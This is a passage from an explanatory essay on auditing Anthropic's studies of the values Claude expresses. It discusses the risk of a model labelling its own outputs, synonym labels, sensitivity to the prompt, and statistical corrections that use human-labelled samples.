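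The problem occurs mostly when users ask for text that argues for something or expresses a belief. The reviewers found it harder to distinguish the model's values from those of the text in real-world material, such as marketing, than in fiction. The labeller also classed too many responses as strong support for the user's values when users asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post.

A high residual for religious devotion in prayer writing could therefore describe the text accurately but mislead an auditor about the model. The researchers also used a second prompt that partly avoids this problem. It asked only for values that Claude stated explicitly, and told the labeller not to count text that was only as value-laden as the user's instructions required. The main prompt had no such rule. An auditor could have the labeller record whether each value appears in the model's own advice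 or in text it wrote for the user, then build a separate table for each case.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

Claude models labelled Claude's responses in both of Anthropic's studies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to find helpfulness, but they argue that a related model may also read the responses more accurately because it may better understand the principles behind them. Their prompts did not tell the labelling model that the assistant was Claude, though they note that it is often recognisable as Claude.

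The reply is plausible, but the validation did not test it. Researchers could test it by having another company's model label the same conversations, then comparing both sets of labels with labels from people who had seen neither set. Agreement between the two models would not be enough, because they could share the same mistakes.

Overcounting helpfulness distorts comparisons between tasks less if the labeller does it equally in every task than if the amount varies. Even equal overcounting will make helpfulness look less tied to any one task than it is. Comparisons between models are more vulnerable to labelling errors. In the July 2026 study, the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, according to The Decoder, so it labelled its own responses as well as those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If it interpreted its own style differently from theirs, the models would appear to differ more or less than they do.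 Controlling for task, topic and users' values would not remove this error.

Anthropic argued that the results reflect something real because they match how staff and users perceive the models. For example, Sonnet 4.6 came out as warm, and users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. As The Decoder points out, the profiles match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so this agreement is not an independent check.

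Anthropic also reviewed labels manually and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation keeps a conversation's content roughly constant, so a labeller that works equally well in every language should find nearly the same values in each version. However, a translator can make a reply more formal or polite, and the study covered 20 languages, more than the test did. Anthropic did not rule out remaining language bias.

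An auditor could run a similar test for tasks by taking replies about setting limits and showing each one to the labeller twice, once after a question about a partner and once after a question about a colleague. If the labeller recorded healthy boundaries more often in the first case, the request would be influencing the label. Some influence is legitimate, because the same sentence can express different values in different situations, so people would also have to judge a sample of the pairs.

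### One value under several names

Because the labeller in *Values in the Wild* named values freely, it could give the same value different names. How this affects the statistics depends on whether the choice of name is related to the task. Suppose it calls some cases of healthy boundaries "personal boundaries" instead:

| Label (invented counts) | Relationship advice | All other tasks | Observed ÷ expected | Adjusted residual | G² |
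|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name for every case | 200 | 300 | 20 | 60.8 | 923 |
| Two names used equally in every task (each) | 100 | 150 | 20 | 43.0 | 457 |
| Names that depend on the task: "healthy boundaries" | 190 | 60 | 38 | 83.7 | 1,232 |
| Names that depend on the task: "personal boundaries" | 10 | 240 | 2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

If the labeller uses both names equally in every task, each name has less evidence but the same ratio. If it mostly uses "healthy boundaries" for couples and "personal boundaries" for everyone else, the first label looks more distinctive than the value is, and the second looks barely distinctive.

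The real labels give reason to expect this. Huang and colleagues found "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" in the workplace and "learner autonomy" in education. They present these as examples of autonomy depending on context, and the differences may be meaningful. But "patient autonomy" would be overrepresented in medical conversations even if the model gave autonomy equal weight everywhere, because the label names the setting. The same may be true of "historical accuracy", which stood out in the analysis of controversial events. "Accuracy" was a separate label, found in 5.3 percent of conversations. If the labeller tends to write "historical accuracy" whenever accuracy concerns history, part of that result reflects the labeller's choice of words. Merging the two labels would show how much more common accuracy of any kind is in that task.

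Merging value labels changes every statistic, because it changes both observed and expected counts. It also lowers the significance threshold. For example, with 339 values instead of 3,307, the Bonferroni cut-off for one task falls from 4.33 to about 3.8. Merging can keep a rare value in the data, too. If 12 conversations express the same value under four names, with three conversations each, every name may fall below a privacy minimum that the merged value might meet.

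But merging labels can also hide differences between tasks. If "healthy boundaries" were merged with a value that is rare in relationship advice, the combined group could have an unremarkable rate there. For their 2025 taxonomy, Huang and colleagues converted the labels into numerical representations of their meaning, clustered them, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku propose broader categories. They then revised the names and descriptions by hand. This reduced 3,307 values to 266 groups, then 26, then five. For the 2026 study, Anthropic merged the labels by hand.

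Automatic grouping of free-text answers is not fully repeatable. Anthropic notes that two runs of its tool on the same data produce different clusters, and that small changes in Claude's wording can split one topic across several. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and free-text answers to learn what each category contains. An auditor should decide which value labels to merge before looking at the tasks, then repeat the analysis with finer and broader groups, because a result that appears at only one level of grouping may depend on how the values were named.

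With a fixed list, false labels can outnumber correct ones when a value is rare. Labelling 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations takes about 105 million judgements. If a value had a true rate of 0.01 percent and the labeller wrongly recorded it in 0.1 percent of conversations, there would be about 31 real cases and 310 false ones.

### How the prompt and the model change the conclusion

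The two prompts in *Values in the Wild* can produce very different labels for the same conversation. For the WildChat user who wanted shorter product titles, the main prompt produced four values, including helpfulness, while the prompt for explicitly stated values produced "none". In another conversation, a user wanted proof that Islam forbids foreign exchange trading, and the assistant presented several views and recommended asking a scholar. The main prompt produced epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise, while the prompt for explicitly stated values kept only epistemic humility and deference to expertise.

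Huang and colleagues designed the prompts to measure different things, so neither set is wrong. But the stricter prompt removed every value from one conversation and half of them from the other. If that pattern held across whole tasks, changing the prompt would change both how common the values were and which ones were distinctive of each task.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling by language models leads to wrong conclusions in social science. For *Large Language Model Hacking*, they repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Judged against the results from human labels, the most capable models' labels led to wrong conclusions for about one hypothesis in three, and small models' labels for about half. The errors included false effects, missed effects, and effects with the wrong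 direction or size. Errors were less likely with more accurate models and larger effects, but they still occurred. Current models would probably do better, but an auditor would still need to check them on the task at hand.

The researchers also showed that an analyst could deliberately make almost any result look significant by trying just a few models and some rewordings of the prompt. To guard against this, an auditor can choose the model and prompt before seeing any comparison between tasks, and publish the results from several reasonable alternatives. If "healthy boundaries" ranks first in relationship advice with every model and prompt, the choice of labeller is unlikely to explain the result, unless all the labellers make the same mistake.

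### Correcting the rates with hand labels

Human labels for a small random sample can correct machine labels for the whole corpus. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the tasks and values to compare, and write rules for hard cases such as the prayer.
2. Select conversations at random within each task, and record each one's chance of selection.
3. Have at least two people label them without seeing the machine's labels.
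4. Use the differences between human and machine labels to correct each task's rate.

Sampling within each task is essential, because the labeller's error rate in career advice may be quite different from its error rate in relationship advice. The people also need to agree with one another, and simple percentages are a weak test of this. If two readers each marked a value in 1 percent of conversations at random, they would agree 98 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for such accidental agreement:

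kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It would be about 0 for these two readers and 1 for two who always agreed.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe one way to carry out the last step in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a rate, the method is

corrected rate = machine's rate in all conversations + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

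Each label is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is absent. In the example with 20 false positives, the machine's labels give a rate of 1.2 percent in relationship advice. If people read 500 of those conversations, they would typically find five false positives. The correction would then subtract 1 percentage point, giving the true rate of 0.2 percent. But the standard error would be about 0.4 points, twice the true rate, because the correction depends on so few errors.

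It is more efficient to read mostly conversations in which the machine recorded the value. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows this as long as the analyst knows each conversation's chance of selection. In a simplified form, every conversation that people read gets a corrected label:

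corrected label = machine label + (human label − machine label) ÷ chance of selection

Conversations that nobody read keep the machine's label. In the example, people could read all 24 labelled conversations in relationship advice and find four real cases. In the other tasks, they could read 100 of the 294, so each has a 0.34 chance of being selected, and they would typically find 67 real cases and 33 false ones. Each real case keeps a label of 1. Each false one gets 1 − 1 ÷ 0.34, or −1.94. This value makes no sense for a single conversation, but it also compensates for the false positives that nobody read. With the 194 unread conversations, the total is 194 + 67 − 64 = 197, close to the true 196. Both rates are now 0.2 percent, and the association has disappeared after people read only 124 conversations.

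The full method also uses the hand labels to improve the machine's predictions, and the analyst can put the corrected labels into a regression. The analyst should compare the corrected rates using a standard error that includes the uncertainty added by the correction. Putting the corrected totals straight into the formula for G² would ignore that uncertainty.

Missed cases are much harder to correct for when a value is rare. To find them, people also have to read some conversations where the machine recorded nothing. If they read 300 of these in relationship advice and found no missed case, the true share of misses could still be as high as 1 percent, or about 20 conversations. That is five times the number of real cases they had found.

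With either method, a poor labeller makes the corrected rate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random. The loss of precision can be large. Baumann and colleagues found that common correction methods mostly traded fewer false findings for more missed real effects.

### When nobody can read the conversations

These corrections need people to read a random sample of the conversations under study, which Anthropic's privacy rules prevented in 2025. Labelling feedback conversations or WildChat conversations by hand can reveal problems with a prompt, but the labelling model may make different errors on ordinary Claude traffic.

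An auditor without access can still calculate how inaccurate the labels would have to be to explain a result. Suppose the true rate of healthy boundaries in relationship advice were 0.3 percent, the same as its labelled rate elsewhere. Then only about six of the 200 relationship advice conversations labelled with that value would be real cases, and the other 194 would be false positives. Few labellers that passed a basic check would be that unreliable. But for the value with a residual of 7.1, 20 wrong labels in 2,000 conversations would be enough to explain the result.
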